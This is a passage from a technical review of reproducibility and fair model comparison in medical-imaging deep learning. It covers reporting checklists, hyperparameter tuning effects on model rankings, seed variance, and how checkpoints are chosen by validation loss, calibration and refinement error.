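Some researchers have written narrower lists that deal only with what another team needs to repeat the work. Moassefi, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Checklist for Reproducibility of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, ran a Delphi study with 11 panellists, nine of them practising radiologists. The panellists rated 27 proposed items on a five-point scale. For each item the team computed a content validity ratio,

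CVR = (Nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of panellists and Nₑ the number who agreed or strongly agreed that the item belonged. The ratio is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if half do. The cutoff was 0.59. With 11 panellists, eight votes give 0.45 and nine give 0.64, so an item needed nine.

The team dropped three items after the second round: the information needed to recreate the data split, the method of random initialization, and the criteria for early stopping. According to the paper, panellists agreed that these were neither essential nor relevant, but most of the panel voted in favour of the early-stopping item. Its two ratios in the second round were 0.27 and 0.45, which correspond to seven and eight votes out of 11, a majority too small to meet the cutoff.

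An item was apparently dropped only if it missed the cutoff on both questions, since an item on differences between data splits stayed on the list with ratios of 0.45 and 0.64. If so, one more vote would have kept early stopping on the list. It would be wrong to cite this study as expert agreement that stopping rules do not matter, and experiments on checkpoint selection are better evidence on that question.

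The final list has 26 items, including the loss, the optimizer, the learning rate and its schedule, and the number of epochs. It leaves out the batch size, the method of searching for settings and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Batch size was not among the 27 proposals before the panel, and nobody suggested adding it.

Moassefi and colleagues meant the list for teams that cannot share their code and data, which is when the gaps matter most. If a paper reports 3,000 training images and 100 epochs, training takes 18,800 updates at a batch size of 16 but 4,700 at 64. If training could stop early, the real number may be much smaller, and the reader cannot find out. The team wanted a list short enough for people to complete, which is a fair aim, but reporting the batch size would add only one number.

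A year later, a committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine produced a checklist for reviewers of image-classification papers. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* (Kline, Kitamura and colleagues, 2025) has 36 items, many with a sample answer. The sample answer on training describes 100 epochs with the Adam optimizer and a starting learning rate of 10⁻³. In this example, the researchers check the validation loss every five epochs, cut the learning rate tenfold if the loss has not improved after 10 epochs, and stop training if it has not improved after 30.

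The stopping rule that the Delphi panel left out appears here as an example of good reporting. Felipe Kitamura and Linda Moy served on that panel and also co-wrote the reviewers' checklist, which suggests that the two lists do not come from rival groups. The example answer still omits the batch size and whether its imaginary authors tested the best checkpoint or the last one, 30 epochs later.

Kline and colleagues are more exact about how to report performance. They say authors should name and justify one primary metric and include the chosen threshold in their results. One sample answer uses specificity at 95% sensitivity, for a model meant to rule out disease without missing cases.

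The most complete list of training settings comes from brain research. Del Pup and Atzori (2024), in *Toward improving reproducibility in neuroimaging deep learning studies*, name 30 elements that a reproducible study needs, ten of them under training hyperparameters:

- random seed
- parameter initialization
- batch size
- number of epochs
- loss function
- optimization algorithm
- learning rate and its schedule
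- stopping criteria
- regularization
- method of searching for hyperparameters

This list includes initialization and stopping criteria, which the Delphi panel had dropped a few months earlier. Two authors wrote the list without a panel, so it has less formal authority than CLAIM, but it is more useful to someone who wants to rerun an experiment.

Del Pup and Atzori also warn that many neuroimaging studies split their subjects only into training and validation sets, use early stopping to end training when the validation score is best, and then report that same score. This leaks information from the test cases into training, which a separate test set would prevent. Papers often omit the details that would let a reader notice the leak.

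The table shows how the six lists treat the four choices.

| Checklist | Hyperparameters of each model | Choice of checkpoint | Metrics and threshold | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM 2024 | All values and any search | Stopping rule and selection method | Metrics with reasons; threshold left open | Required |
| TRIPOD+AI | What the authors tuned and how; fixed values left open | Left open, apart from the choice between models | Metrics and thresholds, both with reasons | Left open |
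| STARD-AI | Left open | Left open | Accuracy measures and cut-offs with reasons | Left open |
| Moassefi and colleagues | Main values; search left open | Left open | Metrics; threshold left open | Left open |
| Kline and colleagues | Important values and any search | Validation during training; kept checkpoint left open | Primary metric with reasons, and threshold | Left open |
| Del Pup and Atzori | Ten settings, including the search method | Stopping rule; kept checkpoint left open | Metric; threshold left open | Required |

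None of the checklists covers few-shot runs. Two require a batch size, but one number may not be enough for few-shot runs, because the batch size may change with the number of labelled examples, as it did in the SonoBase comparison. When it does, the paper needs to report the batch size and the number of updates for every support-set size it tests.

### What papers disclose

The most detailed count of what authors report is now mainly of historical interest. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* (O'Shea, Sharkey and colleagues, 2021) covers 186 papers from 2016 to 2020 that used convolutional networks to diagnose cancer from radiological images. Of these, 179 trained a model and seven only tested existing ones.

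| Reported by the 179 modelling studies | Share |
|---|---|
| How the authors selected the model | 69% |
| Learning rate | 61% |
| Optimizer | 61% |
| Batch size | 52% |
| Loss function | 44% |
| Source code | 20% |

At most 44% of these papers reported the loss, so no more than that can have reported every setting in the table. The true share is probably much lower, because some papers that reported the loss may have omitted the batch size.

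Of the 186 papers, 49% clearly tested their model on cases not used for training or model selection. Another 45% mentioned only two sets of data, so their reported results may have been validation scores. Papers in clinical journals met an average of 44% of the CLAIM items, compared with 37% for those in technical journals.

Most of these papers predate CLAIM, which was published in March 2020. An umbrella review, *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025), pooled earlier reviews and had item-by-item data for 421 studies published up to 2024. The median study met 68% of the items that applied to it. Eleven items had failure rates above 50%, including statistical uncertainty, the precision of accuracy estimates and the analysis of wrong answers. The items on training details and on selecting the final model were not among the 11.

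The scoring was lenient. The review counted a partly reported item as reported, and where an earlier review had divided an item into parts, a paper needed to report only half of them. O'Shea and colleagues, for example, divided the training item into six parts: augmentation, loss, optimizer, learning rate, stopping rule and batch size. A paper that gave only the first three would still pass. Many papers could therefore have passed even if nobody could repeat their work.

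For the same reason, the rise from a median of 40% in the 2021 review to 68% in the later one does not show that reporting improved by that much. The 2021 review scored each part separately and covered only cancer studies. The umbrella review's own comparison over time is more informative. Compliance was higher after CLAIM's publication than before it, but did not rise from year to year afterwards. Both reviews used the 2020 version of CLAIM, so they cannot show whether the more explicit 2024 wording has helped.

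Shared code could supply details missing from a methods section, because the training script usually contains the batch size and the stopping rule. Del Pup and Atzori report that about 10% of neuroscience studies share code, compared with up to 70% in computer vision. They also cite a review of deep learning on brain-wave recordings in which only 12 of 154 papers were easy to reproduce. Even good code normally contains only the final settings, not earlier attempts, so readers may not be able to tell how much the authors tuned each model.

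### Repeating a result and comparing two models

If authors followed the strictest checklist, another team with the same data could repeat each run and get roughly the same scores. This would catch errors and give later researchers a reliable starting point. But if the recipe favored one of the two runs being compared, repeating both would reproduce that advantage.

A team could try 150 settings for its own model, run four competing models on their default settings, and still satisfy CLAIM's items on training and selection. It would need to report every value, the range and method of the search, the checkpoint rule, the threshold and the code, but reporting them would not make the comparison any fairer. TRIPOD+AI's expanded guidance on comparing models does not prevent this either. Authors must explain their criteria for calling one model superior, but the criterion can be a higher AUROC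 after unequal tuning.

*nnMIL* comes close to this in practice. Luo and colleagues disclosed that their method and the older ones used different batch sizes, but readers cannot tell from that how the older methods would have scored with nnMIL's training strategy. The team had to retrain two of the older methods to find out how those two would score.

Readers can discount a lead they distrust, as supporters of disclosure can point out, but to discount it by the right amount they would need to know how much the rivals would have gained from the same search. Breen and colleagues' median gain from tuning gives a rough estimate for pathology encoders, but any one rival's gain could be far from the median.

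*Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, from October 2026, describes QUADAS-C, a tool for assessing bias in studies that compare two or more diagnostic tests, including one model with another. Reviewers assess the accuracy results for each test, then assess the comparison separately, because it can be biased even when the results for each test are sound. For example, they check whether the same patients had both tests or were randomly assigned to one. These questions concern patients and the people who read the tests, so reviewers of a deep-learning benchmark would need to add one about tuning.

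The most helpful disclosure would be the results of the hyperparameter search, which Del Pup and Atzori encourage authors to publish along with the winning settings. If the search drew its settings at random, as Huang and colleagues' did, a reader could compare the models on their first ten trials, then on their first fifty, to see which was ahead at each budget. This requires several trials for each model. If the authors ran a rival model only once, on default settings, somebody would have to run more trials to include it in the comparison.

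## Whether fixed hyperparameters change which model wins

Fixed hyperparameters can change which model wins, and in some published comparisons they have. The effect is largest when a comparison includes different kinds of model, such as convolutional networks and transformers, but the hyperparameters come from work on only one kind. Among similar models, fixed hyperparameters mostly reorder those with close scores, and such changes are hard to tell from chance.

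### How two learning-rate curves cross

Under a shared recipe h, each model falls short of the best score it could reach with its own settings:

score(h) = best score − shortfall(h)

so model A beats model B under a shared recipe if

best score of A − best score of B > shortfall of A − shortfall of B

The order is wrong if the better model's extra shortfall is larger than its lead.

Take an invented convolutional network that reaches its best AUROC, 0.90, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and an invented transformer that reaches 0.92 at 10⁻⁵. Suppose each score falls with the square of the distance from the best rate, measured in powers of ten:

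convolutional network: 0.90 − 0.02 (log₁₀ η + 4)²

transformer: 0.92 − 0.03 (log₁₀ η + 5)²

| Learning rate η | Convolutional network | Transformer | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.82 | 0.89 | Transformer, by 0.07 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.88 | 0.92 | Transformer, by 0.04 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.90 | 0.89 | Convolutional network, by 0.01 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.88 | 0.80 | Convolutional network, by 0.08 |

The curves cross at a rate of about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. The transformer leads by 0.02 when each model uses its own best rate, but none of the four shared rates in the table reproduces that result. At 10⁻⁴ the transformer trails, and at 10⁻⁵ it leads by 0.04, twice as much.

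Training length can also change which model wins. A model that learns quickly may lead after 20 epochs and trail after 100. Training length also interacts with learning rate, since a model trained at a lower rate usually needs more updates to make the same progress.

### Seventeen encoders before and after tuning

In 2024, Breen and colleagues used their ovarian cancer slides to train two classifiers for each of their 17 encoders, one with the starting settings borrowed from ResNet50 and another with the settings their search had chosen. Tuning changed which encoder had the highest balanced accuracy in three of the four tests.

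| Test | Best with starting settings | Best after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation in Leeds, 1,864 slides | Virchow2, 69.8% | Virchow2, 74.7% |
| New patients in Leeds, 100 slides | Virchow2, 89.1% | H-optimus-0, 89.0% |
| Transcanadian Study, 80 slides | H-optimus-0, 99.0% | GPFM, 98.3% |
| OCEAN Challenge, 513 slides | Virchow, 78.5% | Virchow2, 79.8% |

These changes are weaker evidence than they look because the winning margins were small. The 100 slides from new Leeds patients include 20 of each subtype, so one slide changes the score by one percentage point. After tuning, H-optimus-0 won by one slide. On the OCEAN slides, the tuned Virchow2 led the tuned Virchow by 0.6 points.

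The comparison is much clearer between ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-L, a large vision transformer, both pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. With the starting settings, ResNet50 beat ViT-L in all four tests, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. After tuning, ViT-L won all four, by 5.5 to 11.5 points. The search selected a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻³ for ResNet50's classifier and 5 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times lower, for ViT-L's. ViT-L's balanced accuracy rose significantly in every test, while ResNet50's scores did not change significantly in any. The starting settings suited ResNet50, so anyone who had seen only the untuned results would have picked the wrong encoder.

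The overall order was more stable. The rankings averaged over the four tests have a rank correlation of about 0.86 before and after tuning, where 1 means an identical order. H-optimus-0 tied for first place before tuning and was alone in first afterwards. UNI rose from fifth to second and Kaiko-B8 from tenth to sixth, while Phikon fell from seventh to twelfth. Thirteen of the 14 pathology encoders averaged higher than all three ImageNet encoders both times, so the study's main conclusion, that pathology pre-training helps, did not depend on tuning.

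However, a fixed recipe could not have ranked the best encoders reliably. After tuning, the top four (H-optimus-0, UNI, Virchow2 and GPFM) had average balanced accuracies within 1.6 points of one another, but their average gains from tuning differed by up to 4.2 points, from 0.2 for GPFM to 4.4 for UNI.

The search also seems to have been longer than necessary. Breen and colleagues tuned in 17 rounds, and most of the reduction in validation loss came in the first few. The first round varied only the learning rate and the size of the classifier. A short search over those two settings might capture most of the benefit, which weakens the argument that tuning takes too much compute. This applies to frozen encoders, where each trial trains only a small classifier. Retraining the whole encoder in each trial takes far more compute.

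### Why a later study found almost no benefit

Neidlinger, Lenz and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their method, EAGLE, selects the 25 most informative patches of a slide, averages their embeddings, and classifies the result with a small neural network. They compared EAGLE with other pathology models on 31 tasks, including predicting mutations and the spread of a tumor. They trained the classifiers on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection, and tested them on patients from other sources.

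Neidlinger and colleagues tuned the classifier for each model on internal validation data to check whether poor settings had distorted the comparison. The average AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.03 on 23 internal tasks, and by more for some weak models, such as GigaPath (0.05). On the 31 external tasks, the average change was below 0.01. The R² between the internal and external gains was 0.04, so a model's internal gain on a task explained only 4% of the variation in its external gain. They conclude that the internal gains were largely overfitting and that extensive tuning has little benefit for models of this kind.

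The two studies agree more closely than their summaries suggest, because Breen and colleagues' best-known figure, a median gain of 1.9%, is in balanced accuracy. Their median gain in AUROC was only 0.005. Their average gains from tuning across the 17 encoders were as follows.

| Test | Balanced accuracy, percentage points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation in Leeds | 3.0 | 0.023 |
| New patients in Leeds | 3.2 | 0.003 |
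| Transcanadian Study | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| OCEAN Challenge | 3.1 | 0.008 |

In the AUROC column, tuning added just over 0.02 on the patients whose data guided it and less than 0.01 on all others, which closely matches EAGLE's results. The gain in Breen and colleagues' study may have shrunk partly because they averaged the predictions of five models in the last three tests but not in cross-validation, and averaging can hide the weaknesses of a badly tuned model.

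Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the metric. Balanced accuracy depends on which of the five subtypes receives the highest probability. If a classifier gives one subtype slightly too much probability on every slide, it can get many diagnoses wrong while still ranking the slides well by their probability of each subtype. Tuning can correct this with little effect on AUROC. Neidlinger and colleagues measured their tuning gains in AUROC, so they could have missed such an improvement.

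Balanced accuracy also rose by 3.1 points on the external OCEAN slides, so external testing does not explain everything. It rose much less on the Transcanadian slides, but eight of the 17 encoders had already exceeded 90% there before tuning and had little room to improve.

The classifiers also differed. Breen and colleagues' classifier has to learn how much weight to give each of a slide's many patches, and it has ten hyperparameters that can be set poorly. EAGLE's classifier receives a single averaged embedding, so poor settings probably affect it less. The benefit of tuning also depends on the starting settings, and most of Breen and colleagues' encoders started with settings that suited a very different encoder. The size of the search is a less likely explanation, because Neidlinger and colleagues call their tuning extensive and most of the benefit in the ovarian cancer study came early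 in the search.

An R² of 0.04 is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems. If the true gains are small and the external scores vary a lot by chance, the two sets of gains will be almost unrelated even when tuning chose good settings. A small average change also does not guarantee a stable ranking. EAGLE had an average external AUROC of 0.742, and TITAN was second at 0.740. A change well below 0.01 could reverse that order, though it would probably not close the gap to the next model, at 0.723.

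Neidlinger and colleagues also let one important setting, image resolution, differ between models. They ran each model at several resolutions and reported the best, which was 2 micrometres per pixel for EAGLE and 0.5 for TITAN. They seem to have chosen the resolution on test data, because the averages behind the choice are the same external scores used in the main comparison. The resulting bias is probably small because each model had so few options, but EAGLE's lead over TITAN is also small.

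### Learning rate and training length in fine-tuning

The pathology studies trained only a classifier. When researchers also update the encoder, a bad learning rate can do more harm.

Wu and Papież fine-tuned 12 models on the MedMNIST datasets for 15,000 updates each. They tried learning rates for the encoder of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ with the convolutional networks, and 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ with the transformers. As in the invented example above, 10⁻⁴ generally did best for the convolutional networks and 10⁻⁵ for the transformers. Since only the encoder's rate changed between these runs, this is good evidence that the two kinds of model need different rates, at least under their training schedule.

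With suitable rates, transformers won on most datasets, but DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, had the highest accuracy at detecting pneumonia (94.02%). On skin images, the best transformer, DINOv2, reached 92.02% and the best convolutional network reached 88.13%.

Doerrich and colleagues concluded from their runs at 10⁻⁴ that convolutional networks came out ahead and that self-supervised pre-training did not always help under full fine-tuning. Wu and Papież disagreed on both points. In their runs, self-supervised models did well under full fine-tuning, and better than under linear probing.

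The learning rate may not explain the whole reversal, because the schedules also differed. Doerrich and colleagues lowered their rate on a cosine schedule. Wu and Papież kept the encoder's rate constant and gave the final layer its own rate, which started at 10⁻³ and fell by 10% every 200 updates. A cleaner test would train all the models under one of these schedules at 10⁻⁴, then repeat the comparison with each model's best rate.

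*nnFoundation* (September 2026) compared two training lengths by fine-tuning foundation models for 3D scans on eight classification datasets. Training lasted either 20 epochs (1,000 updates) or 100 epochs (5,000 updates). These were the four best models after 100 epochs by mean rank across the datasets.

| Model | Mean rank (lower is better) | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation, transformer version | 2.63 | 0.748 |
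| CT-FM | 3.63 | 0.749 |
| CURIA | 3.81 | 0.739 |
| VISTA3D | 4.06 | 0.744 |

Even at 100 epochs, the winner depends on the averaging method, since CT-FM leads by 0.001 in mean AUROC. The rank differences between these four models were also within their confidence intervals.

With 20 epochs, the nnFoundation transformer still ranked first among the pre-trained models, although several others were competitive. The shorter schedule put it at a disadvantage because it learned more slowly than some of them. The team attributes the slower learning to the model's size and to its pre-training, in which it had to reconstruct hidden parts of scans.

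The team chose a learning rate for each model in a small search on one dataset of chest CT scans. Apart from their length, the 20-epoch runs used the same setup as the long ones. Short runs often benefit from a higher learning rate, so models with low rates may have done better at 20 epochs with a higher one. The nnFoundation transformer had one of the lowest rates, 10⁻⁴, while two other models used 10⁻³.

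For segmentation, the team cut training from 1,000 epochs to 150 on 34 datasets. The convolutional version of nnFoundation came first on both schedules, and its score after 150 epochs was 99.16% of its score after 1,000. However, this model's optimizer also changed between the two schedules.

### Weakly configured baselines

In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested whether newer segmentation networks outperformed the U-Net, the convolutional network that nnU-Net configures. Many papers had claimed they did, often after comparing a new design with a U-Net configured by hand. The team trained 19 models and variants on six datasets of 3D scans, all on the same graphics card. On five of the six datasets, the original 2018 nnU-Net had a higher Dice score than all four transformer-based networks trained within the same framework.

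Their results also show how much the setup matters when the network stays the same. They trained the transformer-based SwinUNETR in both nnU-Net and Auto3DSeg, another program that configures networks automatically. On KiTS, a dataset of kidney tumors, SwinUNETR scored 81.27 in nnU-Net and 52.82 in Auto3DSeg. By comparison, the best and worst of the four transformer-based networks trained in nnU-Net differed by only about nine points on KiTS. Auto3DSeg did slightly better than nnU-Net on one of the six datasets.

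Sometimes the baseline had a weaker network as well as poorer settings. U-Mamba combines a U-Net with Mamba layers, a newer way of processing long sequences. When Isensee and colleagues switched those layers off, one version's score on abdominal scans fell only from 89.13 to 89.04. They attribute U-Mamba's originally reported advantage to its stronger U-Net.

The benchmark is good evidence that many claims of superiority do not hold against a well-configured baseline, but it does not show how well the newer networks could perform. Its authors, who develop nnU-Net, gave the competing networks automatic or default settings without a full search and lowered the learning rate only if training failed. They defend this by arguing that manual tuning is error-prone even with equal budgets.

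More recent results are consistent with this. On its 34 segmentation datasets, *nnFoundation* found that none of the earlier foundation models beat an nnU-Net trained from scratch, although several had looked competitive in narrower tests. The convolutional nnFoundation model beat it by 1.9 Dice points. The two teams overlap, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

### When a difference exceeds chance

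A change in ranking means little if retraining the same models could also have produced it. *Nanopath* (November 2026) measures this kind of variation. It describes an open contest in which people and AI agents train small pathology encoders under a fixed limit on data and computing, usually in about an hour on one graphics card. Each encoder then receives a score between 0 and 1 on a fixed set of tests. By September 2026, the contest had received 1,269 runs from 20 contributors.

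The organizers trained each of two recipes three times, changing only the random seed.

| Recipe | Three scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.6197, 0.6202, 0.6160 | 0.6186 | 0.0023 |
| Robust-norm | 0.6453, 0.6452, 0.6460 | 0.6455 | 0.0004 |

The recipes differ by 0.027, far more than variation between seeds can explain. The pooled standard deviation is 0.0017, so the organizers treat a gain of 0.004 as a reliable improvement.

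That threshold is somewhat lenient for single runs. The difference between two runs varies more than either run alone, with a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0017, or 0.0024. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a new run of an unchanged recipe would beat an old one by 0.004 or more about one time in 20, or about one time in nine for the main recipe, which varied more. Six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.005. Some of the more than a thousand submissions will look like improvements by luck, so the organizers retrain promising entries with new seeds.

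The 0.004 figure cannot be applied to other benchmarks. *Nanopath* averages results from many datasets, which cancels some of the chance variation. The organizers also kept the data splits and the randomness in the tests fixed, so the figure excludes chance variation in which patients ended up in the test set. On Breen and colleagues' 100 slides from new Leeds patients, the 95% confidence interval for the best encoder ran from 83.1% to 94.3%.

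Changing a benchmark's tests can affect the ranking of models more than changing the seed. In September 2026, the organizers of *Nanopath* added datasets and changed the weights in their overall score. This moved the encoder block-strided-cls from 0.011 ahead of another encoder, jepa-fino, to 0.007 behind it, although neither encoder had changed. Both differences exceed the threshold of 0.004.

Some datasets are too noisy to rank models. Isensee and colleagues divided how much different methods' average scores varied on a dataset by how much a single method's score varied across the five folds of cross-validation. The ratio was below one for BTCV, a popular set of 30 abdominal scans, so noise there may be larger than the differences between methods. KiTS, AMOS and ACDC separated methods better. The ratio slightly understates how well a dataset separates methods, because some folds are harder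 for every method, and that shared difficulty cancels out when two methods are compared on the same folds.

Tuning each model adds another source of random variation, because a second search with different random draws might find better settings for one model and worse ones for another. Retraining each model with its best settings and new seeds does not measure this variation. Researchers can measure it by repeating the whole search, as Huang and colleagues did five times for each of their methods.

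## Whether the lowest validation loss picks the right checkpoint

Even with fixed hyperparameters, each training run produces dozens of checkpoints, and the rule for picking one can change the score. A common rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. In *Deep-learning model for predicting physical fitness in possible sarcopenia*, a 2023 Korean study, the researchers stopped training when validation loss had not improved for 20 epochs and restored the weights from the best epoch.

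Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is a reasonable default, especially if doctors will read the model's probabilities. But it does not reliably find the checkpoint with the highest AUROC, accuracy or F1, because the loss also depends on how confident the model is. Whether another rule would do better depends largely on whether the measure used to select the checkpoint is also used to determine when training ends.

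### One confident error

Suppose a validation set holds three patients with a disease and three without, and one training run produces two checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Probabilities for patients with the disease | Probabilities for patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.48 |
| B | 0.999, 0.999, 0.995 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.99 |

The usual measures disagree about which is better.

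| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss (lower is better) | 0.583 | 0.772 |
| AUROC | 0.889 | 1.0 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Specificity at a threshold of 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

B ranks every patient with the disease above every patient without it, while A gets one of the nine pairs wrong. A still has the lower loss because B gives one healthy patient a 0.99 probability of disease. That patient adds −ln 0.01, or 4.605, to B's total loss, and the other five together add 0.027. Without that patient, the average loss would be 0.005 for B and 0.568 for A.

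At a threshold of 0.5, checkpoints A and B each make one mistake, so they have the same accuracy. A misses a sick patient, and B classifies a healthy person as ill. Doctors who read the probabilities might prefer A, because B gives the healthy person a probability of illness close to 1. But B would rank higher on a benchmark that uses AUROC.

Cross-entropy is so sensitive to this one case because the loss on a single case has no upper limit. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and that squared difference is at most 1 for any case. The Brier score is 0.195 for A and 0.163 for B, so B is better on this metric.

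Similar conflicts occur in real training runs. In *Learning from few examples* (2022), a network learned to tell patients' sex from photographs of the retina. Its validation loss rose for most of the epochs while its validation accuracy and AUROC improved, which the researchers traced to a few confident mistakes. Rising validation loss can also be a useful sign of overfitting. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), which used small everyday photographs, validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6. Between epochs 6 and 9, training loss fell by more than 60%, but validation accuracy dropped from 74.77% to 73.60%.

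### Calibration error and refinement error

The expected loss has two parts, and they can reach their lowest points at different times. Take all the patients to whom a model gives the same probability p, and let c be the share of them who have the disease. Their average cross-entropy is

−c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p)

Adding and subtracting c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c) splits this into

[ c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)) ] + [ −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c) ]

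The first bracket is zero if p equals c and positive otherwise, and its average over all patients is the calibration error. The second bracket measures how mixed the group is and does not contain p. Its average is the refinement error.

If a model predicts a 0.9 probability of disease for every patient in a group where 70% have the disease, the group's average loss is 0.765, of which 0.154 is calibration error and 0.611 is refinement error. Predicting 0.7 instead would remove the calibration error. Only a model that distinguished sicker from healthier patients within the group could reduce the refinement error.

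Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that the refinement error is also the lowest expected loss anyone could reach by relabelling the model's outputs:

refinement error of f = min over g of the expected loss of g(f(x))

Here f is the model and g is any function that turns one set of probabilities into another. The best g replaces every p with the matching c, and the calibration error is how much this replacement lowers the loss.

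Refinement error is similar to AUROC because both depend on how well the model separates patients, but they are not the same. Replacing every predicted probability p with 1 − p leaves the refinement error unchanged but turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

These invented numbers show how the lowest loss can miss both minima.

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
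| 20 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The loss is lowest at epoch 20, although the model is best calibrated at epoch 10 and separates patients best at epoch 30. Between epochs 10 and 30, the error from poor calibration rises while the error from poor separation falls, and the two changes cancel at epoch 20. A team that corrected the probabilities after training would do better with epoch 30, whose loss could then fall to 0.32.

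Berta and colleagues describe how a deep network's calibration can get worse even while the network is still learning to separate new patients better. Once it separates the training cases almost perfectly, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident, and that confidence is excessive on new patients.

The order can also be reversed. In a mathematical analysis of logistic regression, the team varied how strongly they penalized large weights. Calibration error generally reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, but refinement error reached its minimum first when a few good features were mixed with many poor ones. They suggest that genomics and histopathology may resemble the second case. If so, the checkpoint that separates patients best might come before the one with the lowest loss.

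### Rescaling each checkpoint before comparing them

Since a team can correct calibration after training, Berta and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint by refinement error alone. They estimate it with temperature scaling, which multiplies a model's log-odds by a single positive number β:

z = ln(p/(1 − p)), new p = 1/(1 + e^(−βz))

The probabilities move towards 0.5 when β is below 1 and towards 0 or 1 when it is above 1. After each epoch, the team finds the β that gives the lowest validation loss and records that loss. They keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss and apply its β to the final model. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) had already recommended tracking the temperature-scaled loss, and warned that ordinary monitoring can end training too early.

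With two classes, the scaling cannot change a checkpoint's AUROC, because a positive β keeps the patients in the same order. Sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 0.5 also stay the same, because a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, which scaling leaves at zero. Scaling can therefore improve the reported AUROC only by changing which checkpoint the team keeps. With three or more classes, scaling can reorder patients, because a patient's new probability for one class also depends on how the remaining probability was divided among the other classes.

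In the six-patient example, the best β is about 6.1 for A and 0.33 for B. The losses become 0.381 and 0.411, which shrinks the gap from 0.19 to 0.03, but A still has the lower loss. Temperature scaling can make B less certain about its false alarm, but it cannot move that patient to the other side of 0.5. Also adding a constant to every log-odds value would move the patient across, and B's loss could then fall almost to zero. Berta and colleagues note that imbalanced classes, which are common in medicine, require such a constant. But with only six patients, a second adjustable number would mostly fit noise.

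The method was tested by training two image networks ten times on each of three sets of small photographs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, choosing the checkpoint by the scaled loss instead of the plain loss raised test accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the test loss from 1.015 to 0.983, with both final models rescaled, but also lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 73.0%. On the third dataset, the two rules gave nearly equal results.

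They also tried three kinds of model on 196 tabular datasets. Choosing by the scaled loss often gave a better AUROC than choosing by the plain loss, but the results were noisy on small datasets. The advantage in test loss became clear only at about 10,000 cases, including 1,600 in the validation set. Many medical benchmarks, including BRACS, are far smaller.

In all these experiments, the networks trained for every planned epoch, and the team chose a checkpoint afterwards. Despite the paper's title, the results do not show how the scaled loss performs when it is also used to decide when to stop training.

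### Choosing a checkpoint and ending the run

In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared post-hoc selection with early stopping on the same training runs. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, and a ResNet-50 on two collections of everyday photographs. For training losses, they used cross-entropy, PolyLoss (a variant of cross-entropy) and C-Loss, which limits how much any one case can add to the total loss.

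For each run they chose a checkpoint by each of the three validation losses and by the metric they meant to report. The metrics were accuracy, the Matthews correlation coefficient (a summary of the whole confusion matrix) and macro-F1. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive calls that are correct, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes. The team then measured how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best one in the run:

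gap = (best test score in the run − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / best test score in the run

The table gives the 95th percentile of this gap for networks trained with cross-entropy. A value of 0.312 means that in 1 in 20 runs, the chosen checkpoint lost about 31% or more of the best score.

| Data and metric | Post hoc, by cross-entropy | Post hoc, by the metric | Early stopping, by cross-entropy | Early stopping, by the metric |
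|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 0.312 | 0.171 | 0.335 | 0.434 |
| Tabular, accuracy | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.171 | 0.198 |
| Images, macro-F1 | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Images, accuracy | 0.183 | 0.018 | 0.183 | 0.030 |

On the tabular data, selecting checkpoints by the validation metric worked better than selecting by validation loss when the whole run was available, but worse when the same measure also decided when to stop. Stopping on the metric probably did worse because macro-F1 and accuracy change only when a case's predicted class changes, so they can stay flat for many epochs while the loss is still falling. Apicella and colleagues did not count an equal score as an improvement, and their patience of 20 epochs was very short for a run of up to 20,000. On the smallest datasets, 20 epochs was about 250 updates.

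On the images, selecting by the metric worked much better than selecting by cross-entropy under both procedures. Selecting by C-Loss worked about as well as selecting by the metric, with a gap of 0.014 for macro-F1. C-Loss also scores probabilities, so cross-entropy may have done worse here because its penalty for confident mistakes is unlimited. The team trained these networks from scratch without augmentation, which encourages overconfidence, so the difference could be smaller for a fine-tuned foundation model.

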